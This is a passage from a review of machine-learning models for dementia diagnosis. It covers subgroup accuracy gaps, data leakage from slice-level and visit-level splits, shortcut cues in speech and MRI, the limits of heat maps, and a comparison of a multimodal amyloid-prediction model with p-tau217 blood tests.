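The model did worst on multiple sclerosis and epilepsy, close to chance. The test included 453 people with multiple sclerosis, so a shortage of patients can't explain the poor result there. Leming and Im suggest that the model specialized in the size of structures deep in the brain, while multiple sclerosis causes scattered lesions. This matters for a memory clinic because lesions can also affect thinking, and a model that measures shrinkage can miss them.

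The 0.94 for MCI is harder to interpret. MCI changes the brain less than dementia does, so it should be harder to detect than Alzheimer's disease for a model that relied only on those changes. One possible explanation is that patients who receive an MCI code are a distinctive group, often seen by specialists who order particular scans, and that traces of those choices survived the masking.

The software also sets aside an image as unreliable if the image's 128 numbers lie far from those of the training images with the predicted label. The model scored substantially better on the remaining images, and the comparison with the random forest used only those. A hospital would therefore need to know how many of its patients would get no reliable answer.

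The reference standard was weaker than in Morin and colleagues' study. Leming and Im took each diagnosis from the codes in the patient's record, without a doctor's review. For the general "dementia" label, they accepted a range of codes or a past prescription for one of four memory drugs. At most 487 of the 1,504 test patients with this label had a code for vascular dementia, Alzheimer's, Parkinson's or the group of diseases that includes Lewy body dementia, Pick's and MCI. The rest, more than 1,000 patients, qualified in some other way. The average age of all 1,504 was only 60.

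Diagnosis codes make it easy to assemble data on thousands of patients, but they also preserve errors like those NACC's specialists made with Lewy body disease, and the evaluation counts the model as correct when it reproduces them.

Even this test left out many patients whom a hospital would scan. Leming and Im excluded everyone with a head injury or a malignant tumor, which removed 3,917 people from the test data, or 37% of the total. The remaining scans came from many scanners, so the study is a good test of changes in equipment. It is a weaker test of changes in patients because at least 72% of the people in the study lived in Massachusetts and their labels came from one hospital system's records.

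### Race, schooling and sex

Leming and Im couldn't tell from their records whether the model works equally well for different ethnic groups. The only ethnicity question was whether the patient was Hispanic, and 37% of the answers were blank. Among those who answered, 11.4% of the people without dementia and 6.2% of those with it were Hispanic. Other studies find more dementia among Hispanic Americans, so Leming and Im suspect the difference reflects who seeks treatment.

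*Advancing fair and explainable machine learning for neuroimaging dementia pattern classification* (Ho, Charisis and colleagues, 2026) used better records, from NACC, ADNI and two other cohorts. Of the 9,007 participants, 73% were non-Hispanic White. Those with dementia included 2,237 White people but only 193 Black and 217 Hispanic people.

Ho and colleagues selected 142 people with dementia and 142 without it from each of the three groups, matched for age and sex, and adjusted the measurements for differences between scanners. A classifier used the volumes of 144 brain regions to separate dementia from normal cognition. The table shows its average results after training on all three groups. The White participants' figures and all the false alarm rates are calculated from the numbers Ho and colleagues report.

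| Group | People with dementia whom the model missed | Healthy people whom it wrongly flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 11.5% | 18.7% | 84.9% |
| Black | 30.0% | 14.1% | 77.9% |
| Hispanic | 25.9% | 18.8% | 77.7% |

The model's balanced accuracy differed by only seven points between White and Black participants, but the share of dementia cases it missed was 2.6 times as high among Black participants. Balanced accuracy understates this gap because it averages the rate of missed cases with the rate of false alarms, which was lower among Black participants.

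Pooling the groups would hide the gap even more. In a test population that was 88% White, as in ADNI, and 12% Black, these rates would give an overall miss rate of 13.7%, close to the White figure. A separate AUROC for each group would help but could still hide a gap. If a model gave every Black patient a score 0.1 too low, their ranking within the group and their AUROC wouldn't change, but a shared cut-off would miss more of them. The Boston University model's subgroup scores have this weakness and are also micro-averages.

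Changing the cut-off for one group wouldn't solve the problem Ho and colleagues found. If the scores follow bell curves, lowering the cut-off until the model missed only 11.5% of Black participants with dementia would wrongly flag about a third of healthy Black participants. The model also separates the two conditions less well in this group.

Training data explain part of the difference. When Ho and colleagues trained the classifier only on White participants, it missed 34% of Black and 36% of Hispanic people with dementia. Their method, RegAlign, adds a small number of labeled cases from the underrepresented group and trains the classifier to give similar scores to people with the same diagnosis in different groups. With training data from all three groups, RegAlign lowered the share of missed cases to 14.7% for Black and 11.1% for Hispanic participants. To use RegAlign, a hospital would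 still need reliable diagnoses for some of its own patients.

Those diagnoses may be less reliable for some groups because of how doctors test cognition. Tests of naming, recall or spelling also measure schooling, and fluency for people tested in a second language. Among cognitively normal participants in the NACC-based part of Ho and colleagues' data, White participants averaged 16.6 years of education and 29.0 out of 30 on the MMSE, Hispanic participants 14.0 years and 27.9 points, and Black participants 15.4 years and 27.9 points. If the scores followed bell curves, a cut-off of 26 would flag about 3% of the cognitively normal White participants and roughly a quarter of those in the other two groups. These shares are rough because the real scores cluster near 30.

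A model can learn this bias directly from cognitive scores or, if it uses only MRI, from the diagnostic labels. If a doctor mistakes limited schooling for dementia, the patient's brain may look healthy, and a model that correctly classifies the patient as not having dementia is scored as missing a case. Ho and colleagues matched their groups on age and sex but not on education, so label errors could account for some of the gap. They favor another explanation, that dementia affects brain structure somewhat differently in different populations. Comparing the groups on amyloid or autopsy results would help distinguish between these explanations.

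The choice of measure matters just as much when comparing how models perform for women and men. *Sex differences in Alzheimer's disease*, a 2026 review of neuroimaging research, reports that models' sensitivity differs between the sexes, particularly at the change from normal cognition to MCI. Neufang, Akhrif and Beyan (2026) tried to correct sex bias in models trained on 757 ADNI participants with MCI or Alzheimer's in *Gender bias in the diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease*.

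The researchers measured disparate impact, the share of one sex that receives a positive result divided by the share of the other. A value of 1 means the shares are equal. They say the correction reduced disparity, but it moved the value from 1.167 to 0.823, which is slightly further from 1 and on the other side of it. Disparate impact also counts positive results whether or not they are right. If Alzheimer's were more common among the men in a test, a perfect model would flag a larger share of men, and forcing the shares to match would introduce errors. Comparing the proportion of missed cases in each sex avoids that problem.

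## Leaked test data and misleading cues in scans, EEG and speech

Shortcuts such as the contrast agent in the Paris scans can make a model look better than it is. So can data leakage, in which information about the test patients reaches the model during training. Leakage or a shortcut can explain some published accuracies above 95% for Alzheimer's disease. The two faults need different checks, because a test that rules out leakage can still miss a shortcut.

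### How a network can recognize the person

An MRI scan is a stack of thin slices. Developers with few patients often treat each slice as a separate example, which turns 200 scans into thousands of images. This becomes a problem if they pool all the slices and pick some at random for the test.

Suppose 20 people, ten with Alzheimer's disease, contribute 50 slices each. A random 80/20 split puts about 40 of each person's slices in the training set and ten in the test set. Almost every test slice then closely resembles a training slice taken a few millimeters away in the same brain, with the same folds and skull shape. A network can learn to recognize each person's brain and memorize that person's diagnosis. It could then label all 200 test slices correctly without having learned anything about the disease, and it could only guess the diagnosis of a new person.

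Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, tested this by randomly assigning diagnoses to 200 people from OASIS-1, an earlier collection in the same series as OASIS-3. They then trained three convolutional neural networks on the people's scans. With a slice-level split, which can put slices from the same person in both the training and test sets, the networks scored 94% to 96%. When the team kept all of a person's slices on the same side of the split, the networks scored 49% to 53%, about what guessing would achieve.

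The team ran the same comparison with real diagnoses:

| Task and dataset | People | Accuracy, split by person | Accuracy, split by slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's or healthy, OASIS-1 | 200 | 66–69% | 94–99% |
| Alzheimer's or healthy, OASIS-1 subsets | 34 | 54–57% | 99% |
| Alzheimer's or healthy, ADNI | 200 | 66–70% | 95–97% |
| Early Parkinson's or healthy, public dataset | 200 | 47–48% | 94–96% |
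| Early Parkinson's or healthy, one hospital | 34 | 43–54% | 93–98% |

The Parkinson's networks had learned nothing useful but scored extremely well on the leaky test. Leakage also inflated scores more in small datasets. Cutting OASIS-1 from 200 people to 34 lowered the score without leakage, while the score with leakage stayed at 99%. The networks had largely memorized their training images, and the team did little to prevent it. Better training might have raised the scores without leakage, so the true gap may be a little smaller than the table suggests.

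### Other ways for test data to leak

Repeat visits can leak test data in the same way as slices. ADNI volunteers return for new scans, so splitting the data by scan can put one of a person's visits in the training set and the next in the test set. *Convolutional Neural Networks for Classification of Alzheimer's Disease* (Wen, Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in which this mistake raised accuracy by eight percentage points.

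Developers often enlarge a dataset with rotated or distorted copies of each image. If they do this before setting aside the test images, altered copies of test images can leak into the training set. Test data can also leak when a team reuses a trained network. For example, a team might train a network to separate Alzheimer's patients from healthy people, then retrain it to separate people with MCI from healthy people. If the second test set includes healthy people from the first training set, the network is tested on people it was trained on.

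Choosing which measurements to use can leak diagnoses too. In a study of 100 people with 10,000 measurements each, all pure noise, about ten measurements would pass a one-in-a-thousand significance test by luck. If the researchers picked those ten using everybody's data and only then set aside a test group, the test patients' diagnoses would have helped to choose the measurements, and a classifier built on them would do much better than guessing on the test group. The review *Computer-assisted analysis of routine EEG to identify hidden biomarkers of epilepsy* found leakage in every study it covered that selected features. Only eight studies, or 22%, had at least one analysis free of leakage.

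A team can make the same error with whole models. Suppose it trains 20 versions of a network, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and reports the one that does best on 100 test patients. If the versions make independent errors, the best one will score about 87%. Versions of one network tend to make similar errors, so the inflation is usually smaller. The team can avoid it by choosing the model on a separate validation set and using the test set once.

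Leakage is hardest to spot when a volunteer joins two studies, because each study gives that person a different number. Washington University, which published OASIS-3, also runs one of the research centers that send records to NACC, so anyone who combines the two collections, as Hu and colleagues did to train and test MEDRF, needs to check for people who appear in both. Testing on ADNI after training on NACC requires the same check, because the test would not be fully external if someone were enrolled in both.

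### How many Alzheimer's studies had leakage

Wen and colleagues searched the literature up to January 2019 and reviewed 32 studies that used convolutional networks to classify Alzheimer's disease from MRI. Six clearly had leakage, and another ten described their methods too vaguely to rule it out. The team reported that all the studies had passed peer review.

To measure the effect, they trained their own networks on ADNI and held back data from 100 people with Alzheimer's and 100 healthy people until after peer review of their paper. With a slice-level split, the network had a balanced accuracy of 1.00 on its validation data and 0.75 on the 200 people held back.

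A network of the same type that the team trained with a proper split scored 0.79 in validation and 0.76 on those 200 people. The two networks were about equally good, so leakage in this case invalidated the measurement of performance without making the network worse.

Networks that read all or part of the brain in three dimensions did better, scoring 0.81 to 0.89 on the ADNI test. They scored 0.80 to 0.86 on an Australian study with similar entry rules, but only 0.64 to 0.73 on OASIS, which used looser criteria for Alzheimer's disease. A support vector machine, the older method behind AIDD, scored 0.88 on ADNI, about as well as the best network. All these tests compared Alzheimer's patients with healthy people.

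One of the suspect studies reported an accuracy of 0.99. Two other teams later ran its published code to compare it with their own methods, and both got 0.82.

### Whether the problem persists

The most recent audit devoted to this question is Young, Gates and colleagues (2025), in *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis*. They graded 44 studies by their risk of leakage, using a scale they designed for the purpose:

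| Risk of leakage | Studies | Range of accuracy | Mean accuracy | Tested on an independent dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: the study confirms a split by person | 27 | 66–90% | 78.5% | 18.5% |
| Moderate: unclear description | 11 | 85–96% | 91.3% | 18.2% |
| High: clear or probable leakage | 6 | 95–99% | 97.1% | None |

The studies used different patients and data, so leakage may not explain the whole difference between the groups. Experiments that split the same dataset in two different ways are better evidence that leakage causes such differences. Still, the pattern is what leakage would produce, so as a rule of thumb, an accuracy above 95% is a reason to check how the study split its data.

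Young and colleagues report that the share of high-risk studies fell from 67% in 2016–2019 to 9.5% in 2022–2023. The first figure comes from only three studies, so the size of the fall is uncertain. Although the search ran to May 2025, the audit includes only one study from 2024 and none from later.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that the problem continues. About 31% of the studies in *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer's Disease* cut scans into slices or patches, and few of those that fed them to convolutional networks said whether they had split their data by person. In the table of earlier work in *A hybrid CNN–BiLSTM network with additive attention*, every study that sorted scans into four stages of Alzheimer's had split by slice, and none mentioned a safeguard against leakage.

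Sifat, Akter and colleagues (2026), in *3D MRI-Based Alzheimer's Disease Classification Using Multi-Modal 3D CNN*, examined a version of OASIS-1 shared on the dataset website Kaggle, with 86,437 slices from 366 people. Accuracy was 99.19% when the data were split by slice and 79.25% when they were split by person.

Even an accuracy of 79.25% is only slightly better than always answering "non-demented", which is the label for about 78% of the people in the collection. On 53 test patients, 79.25% means 42 correct answers, compared with about 41 for that constant answer.

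The Kaggle version also labels 285 people as non-demented, while only 135 people in the original data have a clinical rating of no dementia. Sifat and colleagues suspect that such copies count unrated people as healthy. OASIS-1 includes volunteers as young as 18, so a network could raise its accuracy on this collection by recognizing young brains.

Brain tumor research has the same problem. One widely reused collection has 3,064 slices from only 233 patients. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) examined a benchmark built partly from that collection. The paper could trace only 201 test images, about 13% of the total, to their patients, and 95.5% of those had another slice from the same patient in the training set. *BrainFusionNet* reports 98.92% accuracy on a Kaggle tumor collection, with altered copies of images made only after the split and the test repeated five times. Neither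 step keeps a patient's images from appearing in both the training and test sets, and the collection lacks the patient identifiers needed to prevent this.

### The same experiment on EEG

EEG studies are prone to leakage because researchers cut each recording into segments a few seconds long. *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG* (Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues, 2024) used recordings from a California memory clinic, taken from 49 patients with Alzheimer's dementia and 49 people who complained of memory problems but had no measurable impairment. The clinic's specialists hadn't used EEG to make the diagnoses, so incorporation bias wasn't a concern.

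Researchers cut five minutes of each person's recording into two-second segments and trained a network that others had designed to detect Parkinson's disease. Accuracy was 99.8% when they split the data by segment, which allowed the same person's segments to appear in both the training and test sets. It fell to 53.0% when they split the data by person, with a confidence interval of 43.1% to 64.8%, which includes chance.

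The patients with Alzheimer's were on average ten years older than the comparison group. If ages in both groups follow bell curves, classifying everyone over 67 as having Alzheimer's would be right about 72% of the time. The network that scored 99.8% was therefore less useful than age for diagnosing a new patient. EEG may still show signs of Alzheimer's, because the team deliberately left the borrowed network untuned and had data from only 98 people.

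A second experiment tested seizure detection in recordings from 14 people with epilepsy. Accuracy was 79.1% when the data were split by segment and 65.1% when they were split by person. The gap is smaller because each patient's recording contains both seizures and normal activity, so recognizing the patient doesn't reveal whether a segment contains a seizure. It can still help, since one patient's seizures may resemble each other.

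Brookshire and colleagues then looked at 63 published studies that used deep learning on EEG to detect neurological or psychiatric conditions. Only 17 clearly avoided this kind of leakage. Newer work on other conditions suggests that the problem is still common enough to need warnings. *Window leakage in clinical EEG machine learning* covers ADHD and Parkinson's disease, and *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection* points out that the leakage occurs regardless of the type of model.

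Ugail, Wirt and Howard (2026) showed in *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features* that a classifier can appear to detect depression just by recognizing people. Using EEG from 33 people with major depression and 30 without it, they trained a classifier to identify the person each segment came from, without showing it any diagnoses. They then looked up the diagnosis of the person it named, which gave an AUROC of 1.00.

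A classifier trained on the diagnoses themselves had an AUROC of 0.94 when the data were split by person and 0.9996 when they were split by segment, so here leakage exaggerated a real signal. Over ten repeats, the score from the split by segment also varied about a hundred times less, so a narrow error bar does not show that a score is reliable.

Waiting between recordings doesn't solve the problem either. In another dataset, Ugail and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize 15 people from one day's EEG. About 200 days later, it still named the right person 75% of the time, compared with 7% by guessing.

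### A diagnosis from silence

Splitting by person prevents this kind of leakage but not shortcut learning, because data from new patients in the same dataset contain the same misleading cues. Researchers call a model that relies on these cues a "Clever Hans", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's unconscious body language.

The clearest case in dementia research comes from the Pitt corpus, the largest public collection of speech recordings for detecting Alzheimer's. In it, people with Alzheimer's and healthy volunteers describe a drawing of a kitchen scene to an interviewer. In *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) trained a speech network on one recording per person, so that nobody appeared in both the training and test sets. They then kept only the silences between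 speech, joined them together, and trained the network again on those. For comparison, they did the same with Mandarin recordings from a Shanghai hospital.

| What the network received | Pitt corpus, original | Pitt corpus, after noise removal | Mandarin recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole recording | 97.2% | 82.0% | 81.0% |
| Participant's speech only | 90.3% | 77.4% | 73.5% |
| Silence only | 98.9% | 63.1% | 57.3% |

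Long pauses can be a real sign of Alzheimer's, but the team says it left out their length. The network was therefore classifying people by the background sound. If staff had recorded patients and healthy volunteers in different rooms, the hum of each room would have been enough to tell the groups apart.

Another test supported the same conclusion. A network the team trained on participants' speech was 83.1% accurate when it received only the interviewer's voice. In the Mandarin recordings, the accuracy was 64.1%.

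Removing steady noise and evening out the volume lowered the score for silence to 63.1% and the score for the whole recording to 82.0%. The same processing lowered the score for whole Mandarin recordings only from 81.0% to 80.7%, so it probably didn't erase much information from the speech. The 82.0% is a fairer estimate of what the network can detect from a recording, though some of the cue may remain, since silence still scores somewhat above chance. An earlier study had reported 94.2% on the original recordings. The team counted 543 papers that cite the corpus.

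### The outline of the brain

The evidence on MRI is harder to interpret. Before training, developers often use software to remove the skull and scalp from a scan (skull-stripping), which leaves the brain on a black background with a sharp edge that doesn't exist in the original image. In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) examined whether networks use this edge and the shape of the brain, or the texture of the tissue.

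The study used 990 ADNI scans of 159 people with Alzheimer's and 990 scans of 201 healthy people, matched for age and sex, and kept all of a person's scans on the same side of the split. It included versions of each scan with and without the skull, and also converted each version to pure black and white at three brightness thresholds, which removes the contrast between gray and white matter and leaves a silhouette. A higher threshold keeps less tissue and brings out the fluid-filled chambers and the hippocampus. The table gives the mean accuracy over repeated training runs.

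| Image | Whole head | Skull removed |
|---|---|---|
| Normal grayscale | 71% | 82% |
| Black and white, low threshold | 63% | 78% |
| Black and white, medium threshold | 73% | 80% |
| Black and white, high threshold | 78% | 82% |

Removing the skull from the scans raised accuracy by about ten points. Removing all the tissue contrast from the skull-stripped scans lowered it by at most four points, which is within the variation between runs because each test set had only about 54 people. Tinauer and colleagues conclude that the networks rely on volume and shape, particularly the contour that skull-stripping introduces, and call this a shortcut.

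The experiment supports the claim about shape better than the claim about a shortcut. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, and a silhouette shows some of that shrinkage even though the software had stretched every brain to fit a standard template. The contour would be a misleading cue if the skull-stripping program made different mistakes on patients' brains than on healthy ones. Comparing silhouettes with full images can't distinguish those mistakes from real shrinkage, but training with one skull-stripping program and testing with another would help.

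The ten-point gain may also depend on the network, because Tinauer and colleagues tuned theirs for skull-stripped images and then used the same design for whole heads. Wen and colleagues found almost no difference between lightly processed scans (0.85) and scans that were skull-stripped and more elaborately aligned (0.86), so high accuracy evidently doesn't require the artificial edge.

Even if the outline is real evidence of disease, it may be little help with differential diagnosis, because several dementias shrink the brain.

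### What a heat map can reveal

Developers often respond to concerns about shortcuts with a heat map, which colors the parts of an image that contributed most to the network's answer. Tinauer and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backward from the network's output, dividing the score among each layer's inputs until every point in the scan has a share. Another method, Grad-CAM, produces a coarser map of the regions that raised the score.

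Heat maps are good at exposing cues that lie where no disease could be. In the Kaggle version of OASIS-1, Sifat and colleagues' example maps for the slice-based network highlighted the borders of the image and the area around the brain. The maps still highlighted these regions after the team split the data by person, which suggests that fixing the leak didn't stop the network from relying on them.

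Heatmaps are much less useful for spotting a misleading cue when the cue and the disease affect the same part of the brain. Tinauer and colleagues' maps were brightest at the edge of the brain, where both shrinkage and skull-stripping errors would appear. Contrast agent and scanner settings change how tissue looks throughout the brain, so a network that used them could produce a map centered on the hippocampus. Leakage is even harder to detect, because a network that recognizes a patient from its training data by the folds around the hippocampus would highlight the region a neurologist expects.

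Maps can also differ between networks that perform about equally well. On skull-stripped scans, Tinauer and colleagues found that the most relevant areas for the grayscale network and those for the silhouette networks overlapped by an average of 31% at best, although the accuracies were nearly the same. A doctor shown one network's map as the reason for a diagnosis might have seen a rather different reason from another network.

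Few developers test their heatmaps. Of the eight studies in Young and colleagues' audit that used Grad-CAM, one compared the highlighted regions with known patterns of disease. Omarov finds that explanations are often only images, and that no one has checked whether they are stable or reflect what the model does.

Shapley values work better for clinical records, because each input has a name, like the Alzheimer's prescriptions in the Boston University model. But they only measure how much each input influences the prediction, and someone with medical knowledge has to recognize which inputs are a problem. They also divide the credit among inputs that carry the same information, so if a cue is spread over a hundred related entries, each one may look unimportant. And they don't show whether a test patient was also in the training data.

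### Checks that catch leaks and shortcuts

The basic protection against leakage is to assign each person to the training, validation or test set before doing anything else, and to choose features and make altered copies of the data only within the training set. Sifat and colleagues also compared the lists of people afterward to confirm that nobody appeared in more than one set. This check is quick but needs reliable identifiers, and checking across cohorts requires matching people on details such as age, sex and test dates.

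Developers can test the whole procedure for leaks by giving each person a random diagnosis and rerunning everything. Accuracy should fall to chance, and a result like Yagis and colleagues' 96% means that test data has leaked. Wen and colleagues ran a version of this test on artificial data. They copied one person's scan many times, added random noise to each copy, and labeled the copies at random. Every method scored 0.5, as expected. The test can't detect shortcuts, however, because random labels also break the link between the cue and the diagnosis, so the Pitt recordings would pass despite their misleading cues.

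Developers can catch shortcuts by removing the part of the input that should show the disease, such as the speech in a recording or the brain in a scan, and checking whether the model still works. This test is just as informative for general-purpose models, some of which answer questions about a scan even when they receive no image. If the remaining input could contain real signs of disease, as the brain's silhouette does, a model that still works isn't necessarily using a shortcut.

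Another check is to predict the diagnosis from the likely confounders alone, such as age, sex, hospital and scanner settings. Leming and Im did this with a random forest, and the calculation from age in Brookshire and colleagues' data is a crude version of the same check. If the simple model does nearly as well as the network, the network may have learned little about the brain. Young and colleagues found that 35 of 44 studies did not adjust for such factors.

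This method can include only confounders that someone recorded. A spreadsheet of the Pitt volunteers' ages and test scores wouldn't include the noise in the room, which researchers found by testing on the silent parts of the recordings. Testing on recordings or scans from another institution can also expose unrecorded cues, unless those data contain the same cues.

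## Predicting amyloid and tau from routine data

Splitting data by person and checking for shortcuts make a score more trustworthy, but neither corrects a clinician's wrong diagnosis in the labels. *AI-driven fusion of multimodal data for Alzheimer's disease biomarker assessment* (Jasodanand, Kowshik and colleagues, 2025) describes a later model from the Boston University group that avoids this problem by training on PET results instead. The model uses data that memory clinics often already have to estimate whether a patient's amyloid and tau PET scans would be positive. Boston University presents it as a way to screen for Alzheimer's and find candidates for drug trials with fewer PET scans.

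### How much routine data reveal

*Physical activity in preclinical Alzheimer disease* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the study, which combined seven cohorts with 12,185 participants. The study used demographics, health history, genetics, cognitive tests, physical and neurological examinations, and several types of MRI to predict whether amyloid PET is positive and whether tau PET is positive. In *Multimodal AI for Biomarker and Etiological Assessment of Dementias* (2025), Kolachalama, who leads the laboratory, lists handling incomplete records among the aims of its models.

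The model had an AUROC of 0.79 for amyloid and 0.84 for tau, and the team tested it on held-out and external data. Tau is probably easier to estimate because it is more closely linked to symptoms and brain shrinkage, as Karlsson, Strandberg and colleagues (2026) explain in *Generating synthetic tau-PET scans in Alzheimer's disease*. Amyloid builds up earlier, often before an MRI or a memory test shows any change.

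The group's earlier model, trained on clinicians' diagnoses, also had an AUROC of at most 0.79 for amyloid in NACC. The comparison is loose because the two figures come from different participants, but training directly on amyloid hasn't obviously raised the AUROC. The inputs may limit performance because they contain only indirect evidence of amyloid.

Some of the 0.79 may also come from the model detecting how impaired people are. In ADNI, about 35% of cognitively normal volunteers, 55% of those with MCI and 75% of those with mild dementia were amyloid-positive. In a group with equal numbers of each, a model that knew only the stage of impairment would have an AUROC of 0.68 for amyloid. A useful model has to beat that, and ideally developers would report its AUROC separately for each stage.

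According to Wang and colleagues, the Alzheimer's Association's 2025 guideline conditionally recommends blood tests with at least 90% sensitivity and 75% specificity for deciding which specialist-clinic patients need further testing. To replace PET or spinal fluid tests, a blood test should reach 90% on both measures. If the Boston model's scores follow bell curves of equal width in people with and without amyloid, its specificity for amyloid would be about 44% at 90% sensitivity. On the same assumption, a test would need an AUROC of about 0.92 to meet the lower standard and 0.965 to meet the higher one.

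### What a positive result leaves open

Using PET results as the label removes most of the incorporation bias that affected the ten-cause model, because memory scores play no part in deciding whether a scan shows amyloid. It also keeps many wrong diagnoses out of the training data. Kwon, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Blood biomarkers to improve dementia diagnostic accuracy*, analyzed Bio-Hermes, a US study of people aged 60 to 85. Of 248 participants with a clinical diagnosis of probable Alzheimer's disease, 96 (39%) had no amyloid.

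PET labels also contain errors. Specialists usually judge a scan positive or negative by eye, although the amount of amyloid varies continuously. *Machine learning for the prediction of amyloid PET positivity* (Liang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant whose scan a reader had called negative. The scan measured 33.8 on the centiloid scale, a standard measure of amyloid on which values above 30 generally count as positive. The model had predicted a positive scan, and the evaluation counted that as a mistake.

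Autopsy would be a stricter check. For a different model, which estimates tau PET from MRI, *Neuropathologically validated MRI to tau PET synthesis via Covariate-modulated attention networks* describes setting aside 99 ADNI participants whose tau had been staged at autopsy.

The larger problem is that amyloid doesn't establish the cause of someone's dementia. *Plasma tau biomarkers for biological staging of Alzheimer's disease* describes a Swedish research cohort in which 82 of 273 people without cognitive impairment (30%) had amyloid, as did 18 of 113 people with neurodegenerative diseases other than Alzheimer's. *Prediction of continuous amyloid positron emission tomography with fluid measures* reports that the cohort recruited extra healthy carriers of APOE ε4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's, so the 30% may be higher than in the general population.

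In Wei and colleagues' autopsy data, 42% of the people with Alzheimer's disease also had Lewy body disease. A perfect test for Alzheimer's proteins would be positive in all of them but would not detect the Lewy body disease, so a doctor who stopped looking after a positive result would miss it. The ten-cause model at least has a separate score for Lewy body dementia, though the evidence for that score is weak.

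Other researchers are looking for blood proteins that could fill this gap. Spichak reports that a team at Washington University in St. Louis used AI to search the blood proteins of more than 3,200 people with various dementias for a combination that could help tell the diseases apart. The resulting panel measures 15 proteins.

### Blood tests for the same target

Blood tests that measure p-tau217, a form of the tau protein that starts to rise as amyloid builds up, compete directly with the Boston model. Lumipulse, the first one the FDA cleared, measures the ratio of p-tau217 to a form of amyloid in the blood and is meant for people aged 55 and over with signs of Alzheimer's. Later in 2025, the FDA cleared a Roche test for ruling out Alzheimer's in primary care. On August 24, 2026, it cleared Roche's Elecsys pTau217, which doctors can use to rule amyloid in or out in primary and specialist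 care (Alzheimer's Association, 2026).

The studies behind the clearances were small, but their results were strong. In the Lumipulse study of 499 people with cognitive impairment, PET scans or spinal fluid tests confirmed 91.7% of positive results and 97.3% of negative ones (epocrates, *FDA greenlights first blood test to aid Alzheimer's diagnosis*, 2025). Roche's rule-out test had a negative predictive value (the share of negative results that are correct) of 97.9% among 312 people (Alzheimer Europe, *FDA approves Roche's blood test to rule out AD pathology*).

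Negative predictive value, like PPV, depends on how common amyloid is. In *Elecsys pTau217 plasma immunoassay detection of amyloid pathology in clinical cohorts*, a prototype of the Elecsys p-tau217 test had a negative predictive value of 98.6% in people without cognitive impairment and 92.5% in people with it, at a single cut-off. Amyloid is more common among people with impairment, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

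In *Plasma phospho-tau217 for Alzheimer's disease diagnosis in primary and secondary care*, a Lumipulse p-tau217 test had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.96 in five groups of patients with symptoms. With a single cut-off, it was right for 89% to 91% of patients in specialist clinics. Using two cut-offs, a low one to rule out Alzheimer's changes and a high one to rule them in, raised accuracy to between 92% and 94%, but 12% to 17% of patients fell between the cut-offs and would have needed another test. That share was 19% to 20% among the oldest patients and those with chronic kidney disease.

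The size of this uncertain band depends on how strict the cut-offs are. The table shows results from *Clinical performance of the fully automated Lumipulse plasma p-tau217 assay* for 148 patients with MCI or mild dementia.

| Sensitivity and specificity used to set the two cut-offs | Patients with an uncertain result | Amyloid missed | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 17% | 9 | 6 |
| 95% | 30% | 5 | 3 |
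| 97.5% | 43% | 2 | 3 |

Other clinics found similar or wider bands of uncertain results. In *Predictive Ability of Plasma p-tau217 for β-Amyloid Status*, the strictest cut-offs left 42.7% of patients at seven memory clinics in Catalonia with an uncertain result. In *Performance of Plasma Phosphorylated tau-217*, 27% of patients fell in the band with the 95% cut-offs and about 61% with the 97.5% cut-offs. Dividing p-tau217 by blood amyloid, as the first FDA-cleared test does, narrowed the band slightly, from 13.0% to 10.7%, in *Diagnostic accuracy of plasma p-tau217/Aβ42 for Alzheimer's disease*.

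The blood test also has a cost advantage. It needs one sample and runs on automated machines that most hospital laboratories already own. According to *Cut-points and gray zones*, testing everyone's blood and sending only the uncertain cases for PET or a spinal fluid test should cost less than giving every patient one of those tests. The Boston model costs little to run on data a clinic already has, but its inputs include MRI, cognitive testing and a neurological examination. For a patient who has had none of these, a blood test is the simpler first step.

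### One thousand memory clinic patients

Suppose a memory clinic would otherwise send all 1,000 patients for amyloid PET. About 60% of patients in the four specialist clinics that tested Lumipulse p-tau217 had Alzheimer's changes, so assume 600 of the 1,000 have amyloid and 400 don't.

A blood test with a single cut-off classifies every patient as positive or negative, so nobody is sent for a scan. In *Plasma p-tau217 for Alzheimer's disease diagnosis*, a study of 163 consecutive patients at a memory clinic, such a test had 81% sensitivity and 91% specificity. At those rates, in a group of 1,000 patients, the test would miss 114 of the 600 with amyloid and wrongly flag 36 of the 400 without it.

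With two cut-offs set at 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity, the clinic would miss 30 patients and wrongly flag 20. If 15% of results were uncertain, 150 patients would have a PET scan and 850 would be spared one. Of those 850, 800 (94%) would get the right answer, which agrees with the published accuracy. In the study of 163 patients, similar cut-offs would have avoided only 65% of spinal taps, so a more cautious estimate is that 650 patients would be spared a scan.

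If the Boston model's scores follow bell curves, its AUROC of 0.79 implies that cut-offs with the same error rates would leave roughly 64% of patients uncertain. The same calculation for an AUROC of 0.96 leaves 15% uncertain, close to what the blood test achieved in practice, so the method seems reasonable.

| Approach | Patients spared a PET scan | Amyloid missed | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
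| Blood test, one cut-off | 1,000 | 114 | 36 |
| Blood test, two cut-offs, 15% uncertain | 850 | 30 | 20 |
| Blood test, two cut-offs, 35% uncertain | 650 | 30 | 20 |
| Boston model, two cut-offs (estimate) | 360 | 30 | 20 |
| Boston model, one cut-off at 90% sensitivity (estimate) | 1,000 | 60 | 220 |

For the same number of mistakes, the blood test spares roughly twice as many patients a scan as the model does. Fewer patients could skip the scan if the clinic required one before prescribing an amyloid-clearing drug, because only those with low results could then go without. By the same bell-curve estimate, about 350 patients would skip the scan with the blood test and 150 with the model.

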